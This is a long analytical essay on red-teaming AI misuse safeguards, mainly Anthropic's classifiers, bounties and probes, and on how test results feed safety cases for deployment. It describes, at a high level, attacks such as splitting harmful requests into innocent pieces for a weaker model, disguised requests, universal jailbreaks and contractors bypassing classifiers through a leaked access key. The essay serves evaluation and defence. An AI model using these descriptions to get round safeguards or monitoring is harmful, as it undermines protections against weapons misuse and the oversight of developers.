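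When asked directly, GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3 per cent of the 50 questions, because it refused nearly all of them. Dividing the requests raised this to 50.6 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent for the best ordinary jailbreak. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dividing the requests raised the score from 3 to 46 per cent, about the same as with the best ordinary jailbreak. The weak model could have got roughly a quarter right by guessing, so these scores overstate what the attacker learned, but guessing doesn't explain the whole rise.

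Anthropic considered this kind of misuse in May 2025 and thought it unlikely to give an attacker significant help, because it had designed its classifiers to block attempts to get dangerous help through innocent questions. The experiment doesn't refute that, because the Claude models in it lacked those classifiers and the tasks were exam questions, which are much shorter than a weapons project. A novice might not know which innocent questions to ask about a long project, or how to fit the answers together. But the weak model did both for the simulated attacker, though it couldn't answer the exam questions on its own.

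The study does show that these requests are hard to detect individually. Brown and colleagues trained a detector on examples and measured how often it ranked a harmful prompt as more suspicious than a harmless one. It did so 89 per cent of the time for ordinary jailbreaks and 76 per cent for the divided requests, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Looking at a user's most suspicious requests together improved detection, raising the score from 71 to 86 per cent when a larger model was the detector, although attackers who anticipated the monitoring could still make it less effective.

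Account monitoring, which both Anthropic and OpenAI use, is therefore a better defence here than a classifier that checks one exchange at a time. But most tests on stand-in questions score each answer separately, so they don't test the monitoring and can miss the attack too.

In the first bounty, many participants reworded their questions to sound harmless. The results also suggest that an attacker with a second model to interpret the answers might get more from them than Sharma and colleagues assumed.

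### Tested systems and deployed systems

Developers keep changing their safeguards, so a result may apply to a system that no longer exists. The classifiers in Anthropic's public challenge covered chemical weapons, and the company never used them in its products. The classifiers it released in May 2025 were smaller and set to raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that both changes might make the released system less robust.

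To check, it replayed attacks from the first bounty that had obtained at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The old classifiers, which had survived the bounty, blocked 93.1 per cent of these prompts or their answers, and the new ones blocked 98.3 per cent. This is good evidence that Anthropic hadn't simply traded away its earlier protection, but it doesn't show that the new system was stronger overall, because people had designed the attacks against the old one.

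A safeguard that is updated often can also perform better than it did in testing. Anthropic generated variations of jailbreaks reported in the first half of its bounty data and retrained its classifiers on them, which cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Building a new classifier took less than an hour, although releasing it could take days. The retraining also raised the false alarm rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent, which might lead a developer to loosen the classifier again.

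A permanent bounty on the live product largely solves this problem, and both companies now run one. This premise is the easiest of the four to make true, but testers still have to attack every version of the complete product.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test much of this inference directly. They could collect attacks that worked on mild questions, have cleared staff try them with secret dangerous questions against the same safeguard, and compare the success rates. They could also check whether safeguards that do well on the mild questions do well on the dangerous ones. No developer or institute appears to have published such a comparison.

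The closest published result is in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), where attacks developed on a single harmful question also worked on many others, including against Anthropic's classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. This is evidence that attacks transfer between test questions, but not that they transfer from mild questions to the most dangerous ones.

Timm and colleagues found more mixed results across fields. The universal jailbreaks they assembled at random tended to work in only one field, while those the experienced red-teamer designed more often worked in three or more. Skilled attackers may find methods that carry over better between fields. If so, there is serious reason to worry that a jailbreak an expert finds on a mild question would also work on dangerous ones.

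*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more gradual check for tests of harmful help, which researchers could adapt to safeguards. They would measure how similar various tasks are, then confirm that results on the stand-ins predict results on similar tasks before relying on them for less similar ones. The paper suggests, as an example, that a prediction is adequate if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in results. That threshold is low for a decision about weapons, but no developer has publicly shown that its stand-ins meet it.

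Anthropic has most of what it needs for the direct comparison, including thousands of recorded attacks and a set of confidential expert questions. It could publish the success rates without revealing the attacks or the questions.

### Which results carry over best

Until someone runs that experiment, a safeguard's failure on stand-in questions usually supports a firmer conclusion than its success, as it did in the Purple Problem. Even if every attacker fails, the safeguard may be weak on questions that nobody asked.

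Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues mathematically that a clean result on one set of requests puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another set unless some assumption connects them. If the bread classifier recognised every question about loaves but none about flatbreads, it could pass a million tests on loaves and still let through every question about flatbreads.

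*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a similar argument about tests of a model's abilities. These tests show only the least a model can do, because a model that fails a task might succeed with better tools. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, exploited 5 per cent of software flaws of one kind in an early test and 71 per cent when researchers gave it a better setup. Likewise, a successful jailbreak shows the least that attackers can achieve, but a failed one doesn't rule out that they could achieve more.

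Neither a pass nor a failure on stand-in questions always carries over to real ones. A failure carries over only if the safeguard is meant to cover both kinds of request. The ten-minute jailbreaks that Davies described were genuine, but they were poor evidence about biological safeguards that took five hours to break.

Good test results can be strong evidence about the questions that testers sampled. Kaur considers a test of 520 independent prompts and compares two possible failure rates, 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. Finding no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Finding one failure still favours it by about 7 to 1, because the higher rate would produce about five failures on average.

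A test that finds no failures quickly becomes weaker evidence as failures get rarer. If the possible failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, finding no failures favours the lower rate by only about 1.3 to 1, and finding a single failure favours the higher rate by only about 1.5 to 1. But one confirmed universal jailbreak disproves a developer's claim that none exists, however many other jailbreak attempts failed, because that claim isn't an estimate of a rate.

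Anthropic's 99.7 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that its classifiers stopped known techniques on questions like the 25 it tested. It is weaker evidence about new techniques, and weaker still about questions the expert didn't think to write. A universal jailbreak on the same 25 questions would have been enough to show that the classifiers needed repair.

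## Whether results on a weaker model hold for a stronger one

A company that tests its safeguards early has to test them on a weaker model than the one that will need them. Anthropic did this with its classifiers, which it moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Until a model can give real help with weapons, its own weakness is a second protection. Someone who got past the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still have had a model that couldn't help much with a weapon. That protection disappears once a model can give real help, so the classifiers have to work without it for the first time on a model that attackers have hardly studied.

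Suppose the bread company tested its classifier on a model that could barely bake. The next model can bake expertly, read obscure codes and run a test kitchen. The rule against recipes hasn't changed, but attackers now have more ways to ask for a recipe and get better bread if they succeed.

### What a stronger model gives an attacker

A disguised request works only if the main model can interpret it and the classifier misses it. Suppose attackers know 10,000 ways to disguise a request about bread. The old model can interpret 2,000 of them, and the classifier catches 98 per cent of those, so 40 work. The new model can interpret 5,000. If the same classifier catches only 90 per cent of the additional 3,000, because nobody trained it on them, another 300 work, for a total of 340.

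Rerunning an old test on a stronger model wouldn't show whether the earlier results still hold. In their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues discarded prompts that didn't get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. A stronger model could probably answer some of those prompts, so developers need to rebuild the test for each new model.

A stronger model may also give better answers under a jailbreak. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one jailbreak and to 49 per cent under another. Guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent, so the model kept about 15 per cent of its advantage over guessing under the first jailbreak and about half under the second.

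Both jailbreaks made the model piece together a scattered request and disguise its answer. This extra work probably distracts the model from the question, and a more capable model should find the work easier. Zhu and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax shrinks in more capable Claude models, which supports this explanation. The results for Opus 4 alone can't show such a trend.

Even if stronger models lost the same share of their accuracy, they would still give attackers better answers. A model that normally scored 95 per cent would score about 63 per cent under the milder of the two jailbreaks. That is closer to Opus 4's normal score than to its score under the same jailbreak.

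This matters because Anthropic's case for its safeguards rests partly on the loss of quality that jailbreaks cause. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still counted this loss as a protection but acknowledged that it had done only limited testing. In the small trial, a jailbreak gave novices no detectable benefit, but that result is weak support for relying on the same protection in a model that keeps more of its ability.

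A jailbreak can also do more harm when the underlying model knows more. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards takes this into account. Raters consider how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack requires and how easily someone could find the method. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating.

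One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A gap in a biology classifier likewise matters little if the model can provide only textbook information, and much more if it can replace a specialist.

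#### Long tasks and automated attackers

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on a chatbot answering set questions, and acknowledged that the results may not hold in other settings. Newer models also work as agents, which use tools and might spend hours searching databases, writing code and running design software. The dangerous result could be a data file, with no passage that reads like instructions.

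There is some evidence that protection doesn't carry over well to such work. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained models to resist attacks that had succeeded, but the training didn't reliably carry over from ordinary text to code. Length is another concern, because Cunningham and colleagues limited the recorded attacks in one comparison of classifiers to 20,000 tokens, and an agent's session can run much longer.

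Attackers can use stronger models too. Some participants in Anthropic's first bounty used other language models to help develop their attacks, and OpenAI has since trained an automated attacker for its own testing. A safeguard can therefore become easier to break even if neither it nor the model it guards has changed.

### What improves along with the model

Classifiers are usually language models, so progress in AI can improve them too. Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same amount of training data for each. At a fixed rate of false alarms, larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks. Larger input classifiers also lost less performance on unfamiliar attacks.

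More training data substantially improved classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and adding more kinds of disguise to the data generally helped too. Both results are good reasons to expect a developer's later classifiers to be better than its first ones.

However, a company has to run its classifiers on a huge number of conversations, so it has a strong incentive to keep the classifiers small. The table shows which models Anthropic used as classifiers and which models those classifiers guarded.

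| System | Model it guarded | Model behind the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First bounty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Improved method, automated tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Older system in the later contests | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third of its size |
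| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, with a probe inside Sonnet 4.5 |

In the first bounty, the classifiers came from the same model they guarded. Later classifiers came from Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models, and guarded larger ones. A classifier can improve with every version and still fall behind the main model if that model's ability to understand new kinds of disguised requests improves faster.

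Probes may narrow this gap because they read the main model's internal activity. To answer a disguised request, the model has to work out what the request means, and a probe may be able to detect that. Anthropic argues that attackers can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal activity.

Probes also take very little computation to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier built from the much smaller Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

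The researchers tested a probe inside Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Only about 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier built from Haiku 4.5, but the probe raised more false alarms on harmless science questions. The people who designed the attacks had not faced a probe, so the later contest against the production system, in which participants found one serious break, was a fairer test.

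Cunningham and colleagues had to build a separate probe for each model they guarded, because a probe reads that model's particular internal activity. A good result for a probe in one model is therefore evidence that the method works, but the probe in the next model needs its own test. They trained their probes on about a quarter of the available examples and found that using more brought no improvement.

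The main model may become harder to trick as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker puts text in something like a web page to take control of an agent that reads it. This is encouraging, but a jailbreak is a different problem because the attacker is the user giving the instructions.

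### Does the classifier matter more than the model?

Cunningham and colleagues compared their contests, in which some classifiers guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others guarded Opus 4. They thought the choice of model made little difference, because they considered the classifier's robustness the main factor in how well the whole system resists attack. If they are right, early tests on a weak model are much more useful than they would otherwise be.

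Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers stopped far more of the prompts from the first bounty than refusal training did. That comparison changed only the safeguards, so it can't show what happens when the model becomes more capable.

A proper test would pair each of two classifiers with both a weak model and a strong one, and have similar attackers work on all four combinations. The published contests cover only part of this. The older classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about twice as many serious breaks per query as the exchange classifier on the stronger Opus 4. The better design may therefore have outweighed any advantage attackers gained from the stronger model. If they did gain one, the comparison may understate how much the classifier improved. But the Opus 4 contest had only two serious breaks, so the difference in rates is uncertain.

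Developers could get a partial answer with little effort by replaying the same attacks on several models protected by the same classifier. This would show whether stronger models correctly interpret more of the prompts that get through and give better answers to them. The test would probably underestimate the effect of capability, because real attackers would develop new methods to suit the stronger model.

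The risk from a jailbreak depends on the chance that an answer gets through and on how useful the answer is. It is reasonable to assume that the classifier mostly determines that chance, at least while it can read the same disguised text as the model. The answer's usefulness depends much more on the model and the jailbreak, as the GPQA scores show. The assumption about the classifier is also hard to apply to a system with a probe, because part of the classifier then works inside the guarded model.

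### Learning from an older model's answers

Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model to write examples of dangerous content for their classifiers. At the time, Anthropic judged its models too weak to give an amateur serious help with a weapon. Many of the examples may therefore have been vague or wrong, and a later model could write dangerous content unlike any of them.

The difference between weaker and stronger models is probably a minor problem for known weapons. A classifier trained on a weaker model's flawed answers should also recognise a stronger model's accurate ones, because both mention the same materials and equipment, just as bad and good sourdough recipes both mention flour, starter and an oven. Accurate answers might even be easier to catch if they are more specific.

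A classifier could easily miss a new method if neither its written rules nor its examples cover anything similar. For example, a later model might generate a recipe, written in the language of materials science, for a loaf that rises without yeast or flour. This gap could be a serious problem, and it matters most for models that can help trained people design new weapons.

Anthropic can reduce the problem by having each new helpful-only model write fresh examples before the public gets access to it, so that the examples include much of what the new model can say. But someone still has to write rules that cover the right subjects, and a model asked for examples may not produce the unusual answer that a skilled attacker would get from it.

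Another solution is to block whole subjects, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This protects well against unfamiliar answers because the classifier only needs to identify the subject, but it greatly hinders biologists. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz calls the range of biology questions that the system passed to a weaker model "sometimes comically" broad.

### The record since May 2025

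When Anthropic first relied on its classifiers, it predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, it knew of no such jailbreak since the classifiers launched. The firms it hires to watch criminal markets hadn't found any private ones either, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether none existed or the firms had failed to get into the right places.

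This result is better than Anthropic predicted, and it is real evidence that a casual attacker couldn't look up a working method. It is weaker evidence that no such methods existed, because the people taking part in the company's bounty, on average more than 100 a month, had to sign agreements to keep their findings secret.

Anthropic learned of jailbreaks from the bounty and from outside red teams. By February it had fixed all but the most recent, although the repairs took longer than it had hoped. A slow repair is more dangerous with a stronger model, because anyone who finds the same jailbreak in the meantime can get more harmful help from the model.

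The record also doesn't show that the first classifiers would have kept working without changes. Anthropic revised them repeatedly, and says it generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significantly different system. The good record is therefore much better evidence for a cycle of attack, repair and retesting than for relying on a single test with a weak model.

Anthropic also relied on some older evidence. It reused planning-trial results for Opus 4.6, but these concern what the model can do, not how well its safeguards work, so the company wasn't reusing an old safeguard test. However, its stated reason for a dedicated bounty is a change to the classifiers, not the release of a new model. The permanent bounty partly fills this gap by giving testers the latest model.

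Anthropic's 2025 plan included using slower classifiers to find jailbreaks after the model had answered. By February 2026, the company had lowered the priority of this work because the results weren't actionable enough. It later listed offline monitoring among Fable 5's safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, Fable users also have to let the company keep their data for 30 days.

#### Safeguards on the strongest models

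Fable 5, released in June 2026, was a harder test because Anthropic treated its underlying model as able to help people make known weapons. The company kept the blocking classifiers it used on all its recent leading models and added the broader ones for biology and chemistry, rather than relying only on safeguards that had worked for weaker models. It may have doubted that the existing classifiers were enough for such a capable model, or wanted to protect against trained attackers as well as novices.

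Anthropic responded similarly as its models got better at cybersecurity. It set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block more borderline requests than earlier models' classifiers did. Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, although the company had reduced false alarms since Fable 5's launch.

CyberScoop reports that internal and external testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its release, though Anthropic didn't say whether they found partial ones. Timm and colleagues tested the model independently in July and also found no universal jailbreak, but their grader was imperfect.

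There is less public evidence about Fable 5's biology safeguards than about its cyber safeguards. Its system card has a section on attempts to break the cyber classifiers, including work by the UK AI Security Institute and a bounty, but no comparable section for biology. Outsiders therefore can't compare the biology classifiers with the earlier system on Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic published the number of queries, hours and serious breaks.

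In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, Mowshowitz concludes that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what attackers could find. Anthropic aims to make its internal red team better than its bounty participants. That would help it find weaknesses sooner, but the institute's success suggests that outperforming bounty participants is a low standard for the strongest models.

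People who wanted dangerous help have also tested the safeguards. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards after five cases of worrying biological research with Claude. None of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so they show that Anthropic learned from real misuse but not that its safeguards held on those models.

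The worst known failures since May 2025 didn't involve a jailbreak. The Next Web reports that on the contractor platforms where the biological classifiers didn't run for eleven months, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Separately, in spring 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which the contractors could access without biological classifiers for about two weeks.

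Anthropic says it is very unlikely that the eleven-month gap increased real-world risk. But it raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and concluded that other such problems were more likely than it had thought. These faults can occur with any model, but two weeks of unprotected access to Mythos Preview was potentially much more dangerous than the same access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been. Mowshowitz thinks that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had literally gone around them.

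## How test results support a decision to deploy

Suppose the bread company's red team needs 40 hours to get a forbidden recipe past the classifiers. The company still can't tell whether to release the model, because that also depends on how many people want the recipes, how long they would keep trying and how much damage the bread would do. To connect the 40 hours to the risk, the company needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

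### Inability and red-teaming

Google DeepMind's approach, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), allows for two kinds of safety case against misuse. In an inability case, the developer uses tests of the model's abilities to argue that it can't do the harm. In a red-teamed case, the developer accepts that the model could do the harm, and uses the results of attacks on the safeguards to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

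If the case for deployment is that the model can't give real help with weapons, it holds until the model or the tools around it improve. A case based on safeguards that withstood red-teaming can fail overnight, even if the model hasn't changed, because someone finds a new attack.

In the simplest red-teamed case, the developer argues that if its own testers can't cause harm in a test, outsiders can't cause it in reality. Shah and colleagues call this naive, since a real attacker may try much harder. To compensate, they would give the red team advantages, such as classifiers set to block less or full knowledge of the safeguards. They would also keep the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so the two groups don't share blind spots. Even then, they say, red-teaming shows only how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, and relating that difficulty to overall risk needs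 more research.

### Ten steps at 60 per cent

One way to relate them is to multiply probabilities. The researchers who ran Anthropic's first bounty assumed, from their best participant's record, a 60 per cent chance of getting a fully detailed answer at each step of a project. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten such answers in a row is:

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 per cent

(The chance of finishing the project was higher in their model, about 7 per cent for ten steps, because a half-detailed answer sometimes sufficed.)

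The figure of 0.6 per cent indicates strong protection only if the attacker gets one try at each step. The table shows what happens if they can try again, with the same 60 per cent chance of success each time.

| Tries at each step | Chance of a detailed answer at each step | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 84% | 17% |
| 3 | 94% | 52% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% |

Retries help only an attacker who can recognize an inadequate answer, so the protection disappears faster against a trained chemist than against an amateur.

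The steps may not be independent. Suppose an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of finding one jailbreak that works on all ten steps, and otherwise gets nothing. The chance of success at any single step is still 60 per cent, but the chance of getting all ten answers is also 60 per cent, about a hundred times the 0.6 per cent for independent steps. If the steps were otherwise independent, even a 5 per cent chance of having such a jailbreak would raise that 0.6 per cent to about 5.6 per cent.

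Someone who keeps trying will eventually get all ten answers. If each try has a 60 per cent chance of getting an answer, this takes about 17 tries on average, so the safeguard mostly slows a persistent attacker down. Whether the delay prevents harm depends on how long it is and how long the attacker is willing to keep trying.

### Turning hours into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* builds its argument around time. Its hypothetical developer is worried about novices with little or no relevant experience, less than $30,000 to spend, and enough determination to work on an attack for more than two weeks. The developer has to show that the model with its safeguards doesn't raise the expected harm from these people above a fixed limit.

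#### Measuring the effort

Experts first write a set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number of answers against the hours spent. With ten requests, a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours might get the other nine answers in an afternoon, while someone without one might need ten hours for each answer.

Banning a red-teamer's account would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total. A second red team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

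The developer also repairs the safeguards during the test, every 24 hours or after every three answered requests, whichever comes sooner. Without these repairs, a red-teamer could use a single jailbreak on the whole list of requests in one sitting. The limit is three because, in the example, experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day.

The red team needs incentives to try hard. The example developer pays contractors a bonus for raising the estimated risk, drops those who do much worse than the others, and hires nobody who owns shares in the company. It also lets them search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a novice could.

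#### Estimating the risk

The developer then calculates the yearly risk from novices:

risk = number of attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

The average takes into account how long different people are willing to work. The developer calculates the risk for a world without the model and for a world with the guarded model, and the difference is the uplift:

uplift = risk with the guarded model − risk without the model

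To find the chance of success with the guarded model, the developer assumes that novices make the same requests as they would without safeguards, but take longer:

time with safeguards = time without safeguards + time spent getting past them

Suppose ten people a year try to bake the forbidden loaf, and each would make ten requests a month to an unguarded model. With safeguards in place, each person spends a total of two months getting past them for the first ten requests, and a total of three months for the first 30. Work that would take one month with an unguarded model therefore takes three, and work that would take three months takes six. The percentages in the table are the chances of success, and all the figures are invented.

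| Time a person will spend | People a year | No model | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 6 months | 2 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| **Expected loaves a year** | | **0.13** | **1.00** | **0.26** |

The unguarded model adds 0.87 loaves a year and the guarded one adds 0.13, so the safeguards remove about 85 per cent of the added risk. If the company's limit is 0.2 extra loaves a year, it can release the guarded model but not the unguarded one.

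When safeguards are very strong, the formula can give a negative uplift, as if releasing the model had made the world safer. This happens when getting past the safeguards takes so long that novices would do better without the model. In reality those novices would stop using it, so a careful developer would never count the chance of success with the guarded model as lower than the chance without any model.

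#### Responding after release

Someone may find a universal jailbreak after release, so the developer keeps testing and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month, if necessary by restricting access. The paper checks this deadline with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly fail. With its example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because novices still need time to finish their projects. A month would be much too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

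### What an early test can supply

The calculation needs seven inputs, and attacks on the safeguards supply only one of them.

| Input | Where the developer gets it | What an early test can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Expert judgement | Nothing |
| Time people will spend | Expert judgement | Nothing |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement | Nothing |
| Chance of success without the model | Expert judgement | Nothing directly, though trials with an internet-only group help |
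| Chance of success with the unguarded model | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities | A figure for the weaker model only |
| Requests a novice makes in a given time | Experts, using the same tests | A rough figure from trials |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-teaming | A measurement, for the stand-in requests and the weaker model |

An early test can't produce a useful risk estimate by itself. If the model is too weak to help, its uplift is close to zero with or without safeguards, so the estimated risk would be acceptably low even if the classifier blocked nothing. To learn whether the safeguards will be good enough for a stronger model, the developer has to replace the weak model's chance of success with a forecast of the stronger model's.

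The one input that red-teaming supplies can quickly go out of date. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the company had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with people in its bounties. On eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

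Novices don't have Anthropic's system, so the human results may still be a fair guide to what they can do today. But the example safety case requires a red team at least as well equipped as the attackers. If similar tools become widely available, a developer that still relies on the number of hours humans needed in a contest will overestimate how long its safeguards delay attackers.

### Anthropic's argument in May 2025

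When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy required safeguards that were robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this as a duty to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone get and use a CBRN weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" in the way of that help. It chose not to calculate the risk, saying that no solid real-world statistics existed from which to estimate it.

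Anthropic acknowledged that others might read the policy more strictly, as requiring protection against every possible route or safeguards that never fail. It rejected those readings partly because the policy provided for monitoring and repair, which perfect safeguards would not need. Anthropic also pointed out that when it wrote the policy, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and its main aim was to end that.

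The argument therefore focuses on an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak through an ordinary internet search and uses it for weeks or months. Anthropic forecast that such jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, because they were hard to find, few people had much incentive to look for them, and the company expected to notice and fix them quickly. It also expected fixes for one kind of attack to help against others.

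#### What one day in ten would mean

If a jailbreak is available on an average of one day in ten, the risk depends on how those days are spread over the year. If they were random, an attacker who checked daily for two months would have about a 99.8 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^60) of finding a working jailbreak at least once. If they came in one block of about five weeks each year, most attackers would get nothing, but a few would have five weeks of continuous help.

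Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers, but a person can ask dozens of questions in a day. Occasional access is therefore a serious obstacle only if the novice can't ask everything at once. Anthropic assumes the novice can't, because later questions depend on what goes wrong in the laboratory. This is plausible for someone new to practical biology. The limit of three useful answers a day in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* depends on a similar assumption. If an attacker could save 30 answers in an afternoon and work through them over a month, a brief failure of the safeguards would help them much more than expected under either argument.

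#### How much repair can do

How often a public jailbreak is available depends on how quickly the company fixes it. If a new one appeared every 50 days and each took five days to fix, the model would be exposed one day in ten. It would be exposed one day in five if fixes took ten days, and three days in five if they took 30.

Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that if an attack exposed a fundamental weakness, the fix might take weeks or months. Its main evidence that it could make repairs quickly was the experiment in which retraining on variations of earlier bounty attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 to 0.53 per cent.

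That twentyfold reduction is good evidence that a repair can stop attacks similar to those the company has already seen. But the later attacks came from the same contest, and nobody had designed them to defeat the repaired classifier. In the Purple Problem, defences that stopped old attacks often failed against new attacks adapted to those defences. Anthropic also acknowledged that some attacks would probably get around such repairs entirely and require a different kind of defence.

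#### Other routes and stated limits

Anthropic also considered attackers who find a jailbreak themselves or buy one secretly. It judged both unlikely to get lasting help, because bounty participants and other testers would probably find the same weakness and the company would then fix it. To keep a jailbreak secret, a seller would have to sell only to buyers who wouldn't report it for a reward, and the attacker would have to be one of those buyers.

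Other attackers might steal the model or misuse the account of a customer whom Anthropic had exempted from the classifiers. Anthropic thought its security and customer vetting made these routes unlikely too.

Anthropic was less confident about brief help and other kinds of weapon. It also admitted that it often couldn't tell whether a jailbreak that made answers somewhat worse would still be good enough for an attacker. This is an important gap because the argument relies partly on jailbreaks making answers worse.

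If new evidence seriously weakened the argument, a senior official at Anthropic had 30 days to investigate and act. The example safety case sets about the same deadline, but Anthropic didn't publish a calculation showing that 30 days would be soon enough.

### What the 2026 reports changed

By February 2026, the forecast about public jailbreaks had held up, although Anthropic had made repairs more slowly than it hoped. The company also took some other routes to misuse more seriously than before. In 2025, it said an attacker was unlikely to get lasting help from a jailbreak they found themselves. In 2026, it called this plausible, but noted that even extensive red-teaming had found few universal jailbreaks. It still considered misuse of exempted accounts unlikely, but "not implausible", and expected to grant more exemptions over time.

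One life-sciences company could already use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other people had exemptions, as did government users with security clearances. Contests to break the classifiers provide no evidence about the risk from these users, because they don't need to break them. In November 2025 Anthropic began granting exemptions in large organisations only to individual employees who needed them, instead of to the whole organisation.

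The 2026 report also applied a standard closer to actual risk. Developers of models this capable should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic believed it met this standard. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible" and said the rating would also hold if every AI developer had similar models and safeguards. This addition is useful because a company could otherwise call its own contribution small merely on the grounds that its rivals' models were equally dangerous.

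Anthropic raised the rating to "low" after six months because of contractor platforms where its classifiers hadn't been running. According to The Next Web, the February report hadn't considered those platforms as a source of risk. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors couldn't have screened out even a novice attacker.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it would treat a classifier failure that let its models answer harmful questions as somewhat worse than the availability of a universal jailbreak. It expected such failures to be rare, but one lasted eleven months.

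A more mathematical safety case could have contained the same mistake. The example case includes a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place, supported by the developer's own commitments and a judgement that outsiders probably can't remove them. At Anthropic, however, an internal setting switched the safeguards off. A developer needs direct evidence for this claim, such as regular test prompts sent through every route to the model. Anthropic was already running such tests on its own service and on Amazon's and Google's.

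### Significant obstacles or a numerical limit

The AI Security Institute's principles for safeguard evaluation offer a procedure that works with either kind of standard:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who can use the model and those that keep the others working.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, with outsiders either doing the tests or checking them.
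4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim, and show the reasoning to outside reviewers.

Anthropic's 2025 report covers much of this, but outsiders cannot fully check it. The second step might have helped with the contractor platforms, where user screening and classifier maintenance had both failed.

Under this procedure, the developer decides how much protection is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the main unsolved problem as deciding which measurements of a safeguard developers should use and what results they should require for a given level of risk. Fixed requirements would let others see why a company had released a model or held it back.

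Anthropic has a good reason for avoiding a numerical limit on risk. Nobody knows how many people a year would attempt a biological attack with a model's help, and if experts' guesses range from one to 100, the estimated risk varies a hundredfold. The example safety case describes its calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It also warns that making every assumption pessimistic may cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Anthropic declines to promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers, because attackers keep adapting.

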